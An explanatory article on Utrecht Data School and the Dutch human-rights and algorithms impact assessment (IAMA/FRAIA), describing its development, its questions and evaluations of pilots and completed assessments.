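# Utrecht Data School and the Dutch human-rights impact assessment for algorithms

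## The research group and why the ministry commissioned the assessment

Utrecht Data School, which now often calls itself Data School, is a research and teaching group at Utrecht University. Its staff study how data and algorithms change government, the media and public life, and they train students and officials to handle both with care. In 2021 three of its researchers and the law professor Janneke Gerards wrote the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA) for the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (the Interior Ministry). Its English name is the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA). Officials use it to discuss an algorithm question by question and decide whether its effects on people's rights are acceptable.

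An algorithm is a series of instructions or rules for calculating the answer to a problem. Utrecht Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid Handbook* (2026) gives two examples from government, one that determines when a traffic light turns green and one that assesses who is eligible for benefits. In the simplest kind, a decision tree, people program the policy rules directly. A machine-learning model instead adjusts its internal weights on a large amount of training data, without rules written in advance, until its predictions are accurate. It is then often hard to explain how the model reached a particular outcome.

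Fundamental rights are the rights that constitutions, treaties and EU law protect, such as equal treatment, privacy and a fair procedure. In *Mensenrechten in Nederland* (2022), an Interior Ministry letter to parliament, the state secretary wrote that government may infringe these rights only when a law provides for it and the infringement is necessary and proportionate.

Before the IAMA existed, Dutch public bodies had one compulsory check, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Since May 2018, EU privacy law has required organisations to carry out a DPIA when their processing of personal data poses a high risk to the people concerned. In *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)*, Franzke, Muis and Schäfer (2021) object that a DPIA helps verify compliance with privacy law but leaves out the values that a project carries. A DPIA is also not required for data projects that involve no personal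 data. However, it does include a check for discrimination, as the state secretary points out in the letter, so the gap is narrower than these limits suggest.

### Paid projects as a way into government

Mirko Tobias Schäfer, a university lecturer, founded the group in 2013 with Thomas Boeschoten, a master's student in new media who was unhappy about the lack of data analysis in his programme. According to *Utrecht Data School* (Schäfer and van Schie, 2019), they wanted a course in digital methods and asked public bodies, companies and non-governmental organisations to fund it by commissioning research from the students. Schäfer set aside one seminar group from his normal teaching. The partners' money paid for Boeschoten's job as student assistant, for which the department had no budget. Officially, the group was a project within the Department for Media and Culture Studies, in the Faculty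 of Humanities.

Schäfer and van Schie call their model "entrepreneurial research". Staff offer services, such as data analyses or workshops, at a price that covers costs. The fees help pay for the research, but Schäfer and van Schie care more about the access. A researcher who solves a practical problem for a municipality gets to see how its officials work with data, which an outsider seldom does. Students learn on the same projects. In the group's main course, they spend about three months learning to collect, clean and analyse data, then another three working for an outside partner, usually on site.

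In one such project, students studied home burglary in Gouda, which had the highest risk in the country. They compared burglary records with data on trees, street lamps, dog ownership, neighbourhood WhatsApp groups and the position of kitchens. Some of the data contained postcodes and house numbers, so the students analysed those files only on computers in the city council's building. Several factors, including WhatsApp groups, correlated with burglary, but the students could not establish that the groups had any causal role. The city and the police agreed to keep using the analysis for two years.

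By 2019 the group employed a project leader, a project manager, a lecturer, two doctoral students, two data ethicists and a data management specialist. Students and colleagues also contributed their own time. Most of the money came from outside partners through projects of three to six months, while the university supplied offices and computing and covered part of the cost of teaching. The group won its first two-year project only in 2018. Larger public funding came later. IO+'s *Research at Dutch universities should help prevent scandals like the benefits affair* put Utrecht University's share of one research budget at about 3.5 million euros and listed the IAMA among several projects that would benefit.

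A group that takes fees from the organisations it studies may be reluctant to criticise them. Schäfer and van Schie write that colleagues usually see this dependence as the model's greatest difficulty, but they disagree. The group interviews a partner at least three times before a project begins. It refuses work on ethical grounds or if the work would limit its freedom to publish, and it keeps enough capital to run the course with a single partner. It has made an exception to its criteria for Walraven, a maker of fasteners for the building trade. The group first turned the company away because it fell outside the preferred fields, but later took the assignment because it offered students so much access. Schäfer, van Es and Muis (2023), in *Investigating the Datafied Society*, add that the university pays for some basic running costs and research time, which allows the group to decline projects.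 They concede that contract research alone would create unwanted dependence and bias the group's work towards practitioners' current problems.

This answers the worry about accepting a bad client, but it does less to address the group's interest in its own products. Staff of Utrecht Data School have designed tools, charged for workshops that use them, trained other people to use them and published research on how well they work. In *Public Values and Technological Change*, Siffels, van den Berg and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that acting as paid experts "makes us complicit", and add that it gives them more insight than observation alone would. This doesn't show that any result is wrong, but it is a reason to keep in mind who carried out the studies.

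### DEDA, the earlier tool

The municipality of Utrecht commissioned the group in 2016 to develop a guideline for data ethics, which led to the Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA). Franzke and colleagues first interviewed eight people who worked in or with the municipality. Their first prototype resembled a list of values and rules and gave officials little help with an actual project. A later version included a step in which participants looked at their project through ethical theories such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Ten researchers who tried it had no trouble with that step, but civil servants found it confusing, so the designers replaced it with a comparison between the project and the organisation's own values.

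DEDA is a one-square-metre poster that lies on a table. Four to eight people, ideally from different departments, sit around it for three or four hours. They might include a data analyst, a project leader, a data protection officer and someone who knows the policy field. The version that Franzke and colleagues describe has 46 questions in 11 clusters. The first set concerns the data, from their source and quality to the algorithm and later reuse. The second concerns responsibility, communication, privacy and bias. The questions run in a spiral, so nobody can read them all from one chair and participants have to read them aloud to each other. The designers hoped this would loosen the hierarchy between bosses and employees. Participants write down answers and action points, and at the end they decide whether to continue the project and on what conditions.

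Utrecht Data School's 2022 poster, *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)*, includes the question "Does your model have a feedback loop that could create negative consequences?" The 2026 handbook explains it with a system for planning police patrols. The system recommends more patrols where the police have recorded more crime. More officers then find more crime there, their reports go back into the system, and other neighbourhoods are overlooked. A project team can work out through discussion whether its own model has such a loop, if someone present understands the model. The 2026 edition also covers employees' knowledge of AI, dependence on outside suppliers and the energy a project consumes.

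Zaanstad, a municipality near Amsterdam, required DEDA for all its predictive data projects without contact with the group. The city of Utrecht made ethical reviews compulsory in 2018. The Association of Dutch Municipalities took out a licence to spread the method among its members, which numbered 355 at the time. Franzke and colleagues counted over 30 government organisations as users in 2021. *Introducing FRAIA*, CPDP's announcement of a conference workshop, later gave a figure of more than 50. Both numbers come from people close to the tool, and Franzke and colleagues admit that free downloads make its use hard to track.

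The most quantitative evidence on whether DEDA works is a survey by Franzke and colleagues. At 12 workshops in 2018 and early 2019, they collected 136 questionnaires in which participants rated five statements before and after the session. One statement was about knowing the benefits and pitfalls of data projects, and another was about being able to justify decisions on data processing. Scores rose on all five, most among people who had started low. But the group's researchers had led the workshops, and participants were rating their own knowledge, so the survey measured how confident they felt and did not track whether any project changed.

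In a separate 2019 study, which Franzke and colleagues summarise, Van Wijk used eight in-depth interviews to compare how a small municipality, a ministry and a health organisation used DEDA. Van Wijk found that the method helped people think about complex issues in a structured way and made ethics concrete. Van Wijk also recommended adding a question about evaluating the project later and putting more emphasis on using DEDA at the outset, and the developers adopted both suggestions.

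The field notes of Siffels and colleagues are more revealing because they record what went wrong. They analysed notes from eleven workshops, out of sessions with more than sixty organisations. At one large municipality, participants did not understand the difference between making data anonymous and replacing names with a code. At another, nobody could explain why the project needed the techniques that an outside supplier had recommended. The data protection officer there first heard of the project at the workshop and told the researchers that he would never approve it. Some sessions went better. In one, a team planning to personalise a government website realised that citizens would no longer all see the same information, and concluded that politicians should make that choice.

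After one city council ordered an ethical assessment of every data project, project managers came to the workshop because they had to, and called it a *moetje*, a chore. Some used the ethical problems they found to work out how to present the project differently, for instance as a pilot. Siffels and colleagues found it harder in these sessions to ask whether the project should go ahead at all. They saw each project only once and do not know what the organisations did afterwards, so they cannot say how often a session with reluctant managers still led to a better project. Their observation still complicates the case for making an assessment like the IAMA compulsory.

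Utrecht Data School's *Op weg naar een datagedreven gemeente* ("On the way to a data-driven municipality", 2021) was meant to fill part of that gap. Researchers planned to follow projects in Almere, The Hague, Eindhoven, Heusden, Hilversum, Leeuwarden and Rotterdam. Then the pandemic began, Hilversum withdrew, and only three workshops took place, two of them online, so the researchers relied largely on interviews, documents and the group's earlier experience. They found that it is nearly always one employee or a small group who wants to use DEDA, and almost never politicians. Data protection officers often told them that a DEDA session makes the later DPIA quicker and easier. However, the organisation itself has to carry out the action points, and the researchers expect enthusiasm to fade quickly without support from directors and politicians.

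### Courses, and what Schäfer and Muis want

The group has taught officials as well as students for years. Professionals can join the main course, and Schäfer and van Schie describe a separate one for municipal employees and councillors, with ten four-hour classes on data analysis and its politics. DEDA licence holders learn to lead sessions in a "train the trainer" course. The group also offers a one-day IAMA course, at the university or at the client's office, for organisations that want their own staff to lead assessments. Clients can also hire the group's moderators, though Utrecht Data School advises on its page about the tool, *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)*, that organisations can generally manage on their own. According to the CPDP announcement, Iris Muis, who leads the group's team, developed and led more than 20 IAMA training sessions for over 500 professionals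 in two years.

Schäfer and Muis make fairly modest claims for ethics tools. In a co-written paper of 2021, Schäfer argued that many ethics guidelines give people no framework they can apply, and that dialogue between a project's participants is more useful. The moderators do not give a verdict. In the chapter by Siffels and colleagues, which Schäfer and Muis co-wrote, they borrow the political scientist Roger Pielke's term "honest broker" for someone who sets out the available options and leaves the choice to others. They also insist that a workshop cannot replace political debate. The same chapter documents a drawback of this restraint, which is that some clients treated the session as approval anyway, and moderators who give no verdict cannot withhold approval.

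In her July 2024 slides, *FRAIA*, Muis presents the assessment as one of several measures, meant particularly for high-risk algorithms. She also wants lawmakers who understand technology and pass sensible laws, organisations that apply it responsibly, and inspectorates, laboratories and trusted third parties that can check the results. She lists several practical obstacles: organisations lack knowledge and experience, responsibility falls between departments, people disagree about which algorithms are high-risk, and an assessment takes a lot of time.

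The group's recent work on auditing deals with checking algorithms after launch. An assessment before launch covers only the system at that point, but an algorithm may stay in use for years while laws, staff and data change. Utrecht Data School's *Performance review for AI* presents a method modelled on the annual talk between manager and employee. At regular intervals, an organisation reviews whether the algorithm still works as intended, whether it still fits the work process and whether its purpose is still appropriate. Utrecht University's examples of review questions include whether the AI has made mistakes, who is responsible for it, and what became of the concerns from the previous review. Muis, Schäfer and four colleagues developed the method with Dutch supervisory authorities. *AI auditing through performance appraisals*, a peer-reviewed article, presents the academic version of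 the argument and draws on work with two supervisory authorities. Its central finding is that organisations urgently need regular documentation of AI systems that fits in with existing audit procedures.

How well such reviews work is still unclear. In July 2025 the Centre for Digital Humanities announced funding for a pilot in which eight to twelve public-sector partners would each monitor at least one algorithm for a year (*Data School and Research Software Lab awarded grant*, 2025). Project partners include the Dutch food safety and digital infrastructure authorities and the consultancy Berenschot.

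### The benefits scandal and the commission

In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay their benefits, often in amounts that ruined them. The algorithm it used to select claims for checking gave claimants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Parliament called for an end to racism, "not least by stopping the use of discriminatory algorithms", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *VUB researchers help create AI rules for government organisations and companies*. The cabinet promised changes in how agencies make harsh decisions, how government uses data, how citizens get access to the law and how the state prevents discrimination. In the 2022 letter, the state secretary noted that many factors had led to the scandal. An assessment of algorithms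 could address only some of them.

The Interior Ministry commissioned the IAMA from Utrecht University in the same period, 2020–2021. Concern about algorithms in Dutch government predated the scandal, although Muis's slides go straight from the scandal to the need for accountability. Gerards had written a report on algorithms and fundamental rights with Vetzo and Nehmelman in 2018, and in February 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a government system that combined many data sources to detect benefit fraud. The scandal made the problem politically urgent. The ministry responded with the IAMA and several other aids, including guidelines for the use of algorithms and a handbook on preventing discrimination by design. The state secretary said they were meant to make laws and rules easier to apply.

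DEDA alone would not have served that purpose. Its users start from their own organisation's values, which differ between municipalities, whereas a fundamental right binds every public body whatever its values, and an infringement has to meet legal conditions. Gerards brought the legal knowledge needed to turn those conditions into questions. The ministry still cited a Utrecht report on algorithms and fundamental rights in 2022 when it explained the risks of algorithms. Schäfer brought the method of structured discussion and years of contact with municipalities. Muis, who has a background in law and international relations, had worked at the group since 2015 and specialised in bringing data ethics into public management. The fourth author, Arthur Vankan, also came from Utrecht Data School and later worked on the performance review for AI, but his share in the IAMA is less clear. The consultancy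 Dialogic writes in *Ontwikkeling Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmen* that it developed the tool with the university, whose own page credits only the four authors.

Version 1 appeared in 2021, but its exact release date is uncertain. Government web addresses for it contain two different dates, 25 February and 31 July, and Schäfer (2021) gives December in *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten & Algoritmen (IAMA)*, a page on his own website. Muis's slides link to the government's English page, whose address contains the date 31 July 2021. The English translation is dated March 2022, so the page probably took its date from the Dutch original. If so, version 1 was released on 31 July 2021.

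## How the assessment works, question by question

An IAMA is a document that a project team fills in together. For each question, the team records its answer, its main considerations and the choices it made. At the end, the team advises whether the organisation should use the algorithm, and on what conditions. The organisation can use the completed document to account for its decision.

### Two versions of the questionnaire

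Version 1, published in English as the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), has four parts. The first three cover why the organisation wants an algorithm, what data and type of algorithm it will use, and how officials will use the results. The fourth is a seven-step "roadmap" for fundamental rights. The English edition has 99 pages, including long explanations of the questions.

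*Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) revises the questions after feedback from users and aligns them with Article 27 of the EU AI Act. Version 2 keeps the order of the four parts and adds a fifth for the final weighing. Most of the explanations are now in a separate document, which cuts the questionnaire to 52 pages. The new version has more numbered questions than the old one, though Gerards and colleagues call it streamlined.

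| Part | Questions in version 1 | Questions in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | 8 | 9 |
| What? | 23 | 18 |
| How? | 19 | 25 |
| Fundamental rights | 7 | 16 |
| Closing | none | three tasks |
| Total | 57 | 68, plus the closing tasks |

Few teams have to answer all 68 questions. Some apply only to rules that people wrote, others only to models that learn from data, and a team can skip nine of the rights questions if existing law already settles the matter. A team that has one machine-learning model and can skip those nine has 56 questions left, about as many as in version 1.

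### The team and its sessions

The team needs at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. Gerards and colleagues recommend a group of four to seven people who meet in person under a moderator. In the explanatory document, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) add that at least two participants should understand the technology well enough to question it, because otherwise the whole group depends on what one expert tells it. The moderator should have no stake in the project.

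Gerards and colleagues suggest a schedule of three sessions. The team spends two hours on parts one and two, and another two on part three and the start of part four, where it identifies the rights at stake. The lawyer then researches the applicable law, and the team finishes in a final one-hour session. They also suggest two three-hour sessions or three two-hour sessions, ideally a week or two apart. During a session, somebody types the answers on a shared screen so that everyone can approve them. If nobody can answer a question, the team turns it into an action point and assigns it to someone.

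Five hours for 56 questions leaves a little over five minutes for each. That is very little time to answer a question such as what assumptions and bias the input data contain, so the schedule can only work if the team has collected good documentation beforehand. The team may copy answers from existing documents after checking them. It should start while the design can still change and well before a delivery deadline.

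Interest groups or citizens' representatives may join the sessions or give their views separately. But the required participants are all professionals, so a team can complete an IAMA without hearing from anyone the algorithm will affect. The team must still record in part three what say those people have.

### Why, what and how

In part one, the team describes the problem and the goal. The goal needs to be specific because the team will later have to judge whether the algorithm achieves it. "Protecting national security" is too vague, while mapping signs of terrorism risk at particular locations is specific enough. Gerards and colleagues advise putting numbers on goals where possible, such as needing four fewer full-time staff next year. The team then lists up to six public values that the algorithm may support and up to six that it may harm.

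Two legal questions can end the assessment at this point. The first is whether the AI Act bans the algorithm, as it does certain AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. If it does, the team has to stop. The second is which law underlies the public task that the algorithm serves. Without a clear legal basis, the organisation may not use an algorithm that intervenes in people's lives, although purely internal processes are exempt. Version 1 required a law that explicitly allowed the use of the algorithm itself, whereas version 2 requires only a clear law on the task or process.

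In part one, the team also records who is ultimately responsible for the algorithm and how the organisation could stop using it. Gerards and colleagues ask for this exit strategy because an organisation that has invested heavily in a project may feel that it can no longer turn back.

The questions in part two depend on where the algorithm's rules come from. If people wrote the rules, the team examines how they arrived at them and what they assumed. If a model learned the rules from data, the team examines the quality of the data and whether they represent the people officials will use the model on. Bias can enter through a measure that seems sensible. For instance, if an organisation used interruptions in employment to estimate people's risk of becoming unfit for work, women would get higher scores, partly because they take longer leave when they have children.

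The team also chooses a measure of quality, decides what result is good enough and works out what happens to people when the algorithm is wrong. Overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. For example, a test for a fatal disease may be right 99% of the time and still miss patients who will die. If a system combines several algorithms, the team repeats part two for each, starting with the last in the chain because it is closest to the policy goal.

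Part three covers how officials use the algorithm's output. The team describes which decisions depend on it, whether employees can depart from it and whether they know enough to do so. It plans how to monitor the algorithm and how staff and citizens can report problems. It also looks for side effects elsewhere. For example, some municipalities saved work by using cars with cameras to check number plates for parking rights, but the cameras could not recognise a disability parking card behind a windscreen. The municipalities therefore created databases in which card holders register their number plates. This shifted some of the work to disabled people, who already faced a lot of bureaucracy. Each municipality has its own database, so a disabled driver who visits several towns has to deal with several systems.

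### Testing the effect on fundamental rights

In part four, the team brainstorms all the rights that the algorithm could harm or protect, then narrows the list to realistic effects. According to Gerards and colleagues, algorithms almost always affect three groups of rights: equal treatment, personal data protection, and procedural rights together with good administration. Procedural rights are affected because someone who cannot tell how an algorithm led to a decision will find it hard to challenge that decision in court. The team checks all three groups and usually adds one or two rights from the relevant policy field. For an algorithm that searches social media for calls to riot, these would include freedom of expression and the right to demonstrate.

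Next the lawyer looks for legislation and court rulings on each of these rights. This includes checking whether the algorithm is a high-risk AI system, whether the organisation has to carry out a DPIA, and whether equal-treatment law or other specific legislation applies. Parliament and the courts have already made some of the difficult choices, and the team should apply those before making its own. For an algorithm that helps set the amount of a fine, the law on criminal and administrative procedure will probably settle the question of procedural rights. There is much less law on algorithms that detect health risks early, so a team would probably have to continue the assessment.

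During the legal check, the team may find a relevant law that does not cover the decision in question. Dutch equal-treatment legislation, for example, does not always cover decisions that government takes unilaterally, such as imposing fines or granting permits. In those cases, the team has to assess the algorithm against the general ban on discrimination in the constitution and human-rights treaties, which still applies.

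The team rates the severity of the intrusion only if the law gives no full answer. The rating combines the importance of the affected aspect of the right with the extent of the intrusion. An aspect is more important the closer it is to the core of the right, meaning the reason the right is protected. For privacy, that core is personal autonomy and human dignity. Sexual identity is very close to it, while the freedom to choose a cycle route to work is much further away. The extent of the intrusion depends on how much of the right people can still exercise. A limited intrusion on a less important aspect is light, and a far-reaching intrusion close to the core is serious. Mixed cases are often medium.

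As an example of a serious intrusion, Gerards and colleagues describe an algorithm that uses data about people's sexual behaviour to predict whether their blood might carry an infection. The data are intimate, and a rejected donor cannot give blood at all. Their example of a light intrusion is an app that uses anonymous data to recommend quiet cycle routes through a city centre. It influences people's choices a little, but they can easily ignore it. Unequal treatment on a protected ground, such as sex or religion, is almost always serious, and government can practically never justify risk profiling by race.

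In version 1, the team gave each intrusion a colour. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations illustrated this with restrictions on movement during the Covid-19 pandemic. A full lockdown enforced with fines was red, a partial lockdown with fines for breaking certain rules was yellow, and a duty to give notice of an event was green.

The rating determines how much evidence the team needs in the next two steps. Cyclists lose very little if the cycling app fails to spread the traffic, but if the donor algorithm fails to make blood safer, the blood bank has collected intimate data and turned people away for nothing. The more that people stand to lose, the less reason the team has to accept a doubtful benefit or to choose the algorithm when a milder method would work.

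To test effectiveness, the team judges whether the algorithm is almost certain to achieve the goals from part one. This is always a forecast, because no policy instrument works perfectly. The team can accept a lot of uncertainty if the intrusion is light, but it has to investigate thoroughly if the intrusion is serious. In that case, many expected errors may be enough reason to reject the algorithm.

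To judge necessity, the team asks whether the organisation could reach the same goals with less harm to rights. A blood bank could give donors a questionnaire about their sexual behaviour, but this would intrude on their privacy about as much as the algorithm does. A reliable laboratory test would be better, even if it cost somewhat more. If the available tests miss certain infections, though, a questionnaire or an algorithm may still be the only way to limit the risk. The team also considers changes to the algorithm that would reduce the intrusion, and lists the risks that would remain.

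After each test, the team decides whether using the algorithm is reasonable, given the severity of the intrusion. If it is not, the team stops part four and goes "back to the drawing board". It can then change the algorithm, change how officials use it, or choose another solution before going through the questions again.

Much therefore depends on the severity rating, which the team assigns itself, even though it may want the algorithm. If it rates an intrusion as light, it has to meet a lower standard of evidence. Gerards and colleagues accept that people will disagree about which aspects of a right matter most, and they rely on discussion to bring the team to agreement. The team has to explain its choice in writing, which helps outsiders challenge it, but only if the organisation lets them read the document.

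### The final weighing

In part five, the team weighs all the interests for and against using the algorithm. The interests in favour are the goals, the public values and rights that the algorithm supports, and the benefits to the organisation. Those against are the harm to individuals and groups, the severity of any intrusion on rights, wider effects on society and the costs to the organisation. The team considers how concrete and weighty each interest is. It also estimates how likely the algorithm is to deliver the benefits and considers whether they could be achieved without it.

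In the last step of version 1, the team asked whether the goals were important enough to justify affecting fundamental rights. In version 2, it also weighs interests that are not rights, such as environmental impact and cost. That gives a fuller picture of the decision, but it also means the team weighs savings against privacy. The earlier tests give rights some protection, because an algorithm that fails them should not reach the last step. A team that skipped those tests because the law seemed clear has to rely on the lawyer's research instead.

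Gerards and colleagues admit that nobody can do this weighing in a fully rational way, because it is very hard to establish objectively how much an interest weighs or to compare things as different as efficiency, privacy and environmental impact. Two careful teams could fill in the same IAMA and reach different conclusions. The procedure can still provide a written account of the reasons, which a manager, council or court can examine.

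The team then writes its advice, including whether the algorithm strikes a reasonable balance between the interests and why. The responsible official or politician makes the decision. That person also receives a list of the risks that remain after all the planned measures, and must deliberately accept or reject them. This makes it harder for a director to claim later that the risk was unknown. Still, the flow chart at the front of the questionnaire has only one endpoint, which a team reaches when the weighing of rights turns out positive. A team can advise against an algorithm in part five, but the chart makes that look like an unfinished assessment.

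### Difficulties with generative AI

Part two is harder to complete for generative AI, which produces text, images or video. Public bodies nearly always use a model that an outside supplier has already trained. They usually cannot find out what data the supplier used, how it trained the model or what bias the model contains, so the team cannot answer several questions about the model's origins. Gerards and colleagues advise the team to request documentation from the supplier or invite the supplier to the sessions, and to pay more attention to the output. For example, an image generator may tend to depict nurses as women and builders as men, which a team can discover without seeing the training data, though it will find only the kinds of bias it tests for.

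General-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that employees can use for many tasks, may not have the clear goal that the tests of effectiveness and necessity require. Gerards and colleagues therefore recommend defining concrete uses, each with its own goal, and assessing those. The team should also plan how to keep employees from using the system for unassessed purposes.

Even then, if an American company trained a language model on data of unclear origin, a risk of bias always remains, and the responsible official has to decide whether to accept it. For many generative systems, the IAMA can make officials aware of missing information but cannot supply it.

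### An illustrative case: cameras that detect violence

*Algoritmes in actie*, a booklet from Utrecht Data School (van den Berg and van Berkel, 2025), describes a Dutch municipality that used AI from March 2022 to March 2024 to detect violence. Violent incidents in its nightlife areas were increasing, and it had too few enforcement officers to watch all the camera footage. The system scanned the footage for violent movements and alerted the officers. The booklet links the case to questions from version 1 of the IAMA but does not report that the municipality carried one out. Applying version 2 to the case is therefore an illustration made in hindsight.

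In part one, the team would have had to decide whether the goal was to detect violence or prevent it. More officers on the street might do more for prevention. To choose, the municipality needed figures on how often violence occurred and how much of it went unreported. It would also have had to name the law under which it was carrying out this task.

Part two would have brought out a disagreement about accuracy. The supplier considered the system accurate because it classified most individual frames correctly. But nearly all frames show no violence, so a system can score very well and still raise many false alarms. If 100 out of a million frames show violence, and the system flags 90 of those along with 1,000 harmless ones, it classifies 99.9% of the frames correctly, yet more than nine in ten of the frames it flags are false alarms. These numbers are invented, but the municipality had the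 same problem. In version 2, the team has to choose the leading measure and decide in advance what result is good enough. The share of correct alerts would have been a far more useful measure for officers.

In part three, the team would have considered how officers would respond to the alerts. In practice, officers took the alerts less and less seriously because tips from bouncers and bar staff were more often correct. A monitoring plan could have included a limit on false alarms above which the municipality would switch the system off.

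For part four, van den Berg and van Berkel say the system might affect the rights to personal autonomy, spatial privacy, good administration and equality before the law. People who know that a computer is analysing their movements may stop dancing, waving or playfully punching a friend on the shoulder. The system had also learned from old camera footage, and if that footage was not varied enough, the system might overlook short people or flag tall people too often.

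If the lawyer found no full answer in legislation or case law, the team would rate the intrusion. It could defend "medium" for autonomy, since the cameras watch everyone in the area but nobody has to stop dancing. Even with that rating, the system would struggle to pass the effectiveness test, because officers had stopped trusting it. It would also struggle to pass the necessity test, because bouncers and bar staff were already supplying better information without automated analysis of everyone's behaviour. Either test could have led the team to rethink the system.

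If the team had reached part five, it would have weighed the hope of faster help for victims against the effects on everyone who goes out in the city centre, and the mayor or another responsible person would have made the decision. After two years of use, the real municipality kept the cameras and ended the automatic detection.

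## What pilots and completed assessments show

The Interior Ministry commissioned two studies of how officials used version 1 on real algorithms. In one, published in June 2024, supervisors led project teams through the questions in fifteen pilots and asked participants what they thought. In the other, from February 2026, consultants read ten completed assessments and rated every answer. Participants in the pilots liked the discussions, but most of the completed assessments had serious gaps.

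### Fifteen guided pilots

*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilots, which Utrecht University and the Rijks ICT Gilde (the national ICT guild) ran in 2023. The guild belongs to the Interior Ministry and lends technical staff to other parts of government. The tool's makers and a branch of the ministry that had paid for it therefore ran the pilots and wrote the report together. They wanted to collect feedback and to encourage public bodies, particularly municipalities, to use the IAMA.

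The organisers at first invited only municipalities to join the pilots, but too few applied. They then invited other organisations and still had trouble finding enough participants. Straatman and colleagues suggest that many public bodies had never heard of the IAMA, had no suitable algorithm or could not get internal support for a review. Some wanted to join but had no staff available until 2024.

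Fourteen organisations eventually took part. Seven were municipalities, including The Hague, which did two pilots. The others included the Tax and Customs Administration, the military police, the Education Inspectorate, two provinces and the Open State Foundation, a civil-society group. The foundation had not finished its pilot when the report came out.

The standard format was five hours over three sessions, with the fundamental-rights part in the last hour. Groups ranged from three to twenty people. In large groups a few people led the discussion while the rest were merely present, and some did not know why they had to attend. When only the essential staff came, there was nobody to ask critical questions. Straatman and colleagues recommend four to eight participants.

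Five hours was enough in many pilots, and some teams had time left, but in several others it was too short. The guild's supervisors found many of the questions superficial and wanted to look further into matters such as data quality, but there was often only time to discuss these in the abstract. Utrecht University's supervisors thought that deeper investigation was the organisation's own job and that the sessions could prompt it. The guild told organisations in its intake form that they would not complete a full, in-depth assessment. The pilots are therefore good evidence that five hours can introduce a team to the IAMA, but much weaker evidence that it is enough to decide on a risky algorithm.

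### Sceptics won over, with complaints

According to Straatman and colleagues, participants who had doubted the IAMA were "always positively surprised" afterwards. They liked hearing how colleagues in other roles had made decisions about the algorithm. In the Government of the Netherlands' interview *FRAIA in Action*, the guild's Giulia Bössenecker recalled that employees often knew little about each other's disciplines. Outside developers joined some sessions and helped explain how their algorithms worked, but several objected that the process took a lot of time, which they would have to charge to the client.

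There are reasons to discount some of this praise. Every organisation had volunteered and chosen its own case, which, as Straatman and colleagues acknowledge, made it less likely that a very risky or controversial algorithm would be included. The questionnaire asked participants to name the "nicest aspect" of the IAMA, though it also asked which pitfalls the tool had missed. Muis helped write both the tool and the report. Straatman works at Utrecht Data School and said in the interview that she would like the IAMA to become a European standard.

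The report also contains plenty of criticism. Participants found the process long and some questions irrelevant. Most organisations thought some questions were unclear and open to different readings. Many participants did not initially see the difference between public values and fundamental rights. Several organisations could not tell when an answer was good enough.

Choosing a case was also difficult. Some organisations did not know whether their technology counted as an algorithm, or whether it affected any fundamental right. They did not want to spend hours on an assessment only to find that they had not needed one, so all of them wanted a quick scan first. Rotterdam already had one. In the interview, Straatman said the municipality pre-scans every algorithm to decide whether it needs an IAMA, and has someone sign off on the results and answer for them. She said that elsewhere an IAMA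 often remained a one-off exercise.

Almost all the pilots covered algorithms that the organisation had already developed or put into use. Teams could check whether they had addressed the risks, but it was late to ask whether they needed an algorithm at all. In some cases they found no harm to fundamental rights but raised such serious ethical objections that they had to review the project with the people responsible. Straatman and colleagues do not say which projects these were or what happened to them.

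Some participants treated the IAMA as a test that an algorithm had to pass. Straatman and colleagues reject this: "The FRAIA does not test; it facilitates." If a team finds disproportionate harm, the organisation has reason to change or stop the algorithm, but a favourable conclusion does not mean that it should go ahead. They therefore consider the IAMA insufficient as a tool for accountability or assurance, although Straatman told the interviewer that the completed form provides "accountability documentation". The two statements are compatible if the form records how a team reached its decision without proving that the decision was right. The form's value would then depend heavily on how well the team fills it in. The pilots provide little evidence about this, because Utrecht University in principle did not see the completed documents.

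### Ten completed assessments

Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, read completed documents. The ministry wanted to know what help public bodies would need with the IAMA and with the FRIA, the assessment that the EU AI Act will require. Blijden and colleagues write that this requirement starts in August 2026, but Monterie (2026) reports in *AP waarschuwt* that it now starts in December 2027.

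The ministry invited dozens of organisations. Five responded and sent the consultants ten IAMAs and six privacy assessments, on condition that nobody could identify them from the report. The ministry did not see the files. The algorithms ranged from simple decision trees to generative AI. The consultants questioned all five organisations about how they had carried out the assessments.

With 57 questions in each IAMA, there were 570 answers to rate. A "complete" answer dealt with every element of the question and gave reasons a reader could follow. An "adequate" one covered the main elements without much support. An "incomplete" one was missing, irrelevant or too vague. Blijden and colleagues could not check the answers against the actual algorithms, so a well-argued answer could be rated "complete" even if it was wrong.

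| Part of version 1 | Questions | Complete | Adequate | Incomplete | Not rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why? | 8 | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| What? | 23 | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| How? | 19 | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| Fundamental rights | 7 | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

Together, the rounded percentages for each part imply that about 170 of the 570 answers, or 30%, were incomplete. Most of the answers the consultants did not rate were illegible, because some organisations had saved the form as a PDF in which the text boxes no longer scrolled.

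Quality varied widely between documents. Four of the ten IAMAs were high quality, with full and reasoned answers to most questions. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often only a few keywords long. Blijden and colleagues warn that these figures do not describe IAMAs in general. The sample is very small, and organisations that trust their own work were probably more willing to send it in. If so, a typical IAMA may be worse than these ten.

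Three IAMAs did not make clear what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve. Four did not properly explain the algorithm's legal basis, though Blijden and colleagues partly blame version 1, which did not make clear when a legal basis was sufficient. Six did not explain who would be responsible for the algorithm once it was finished.

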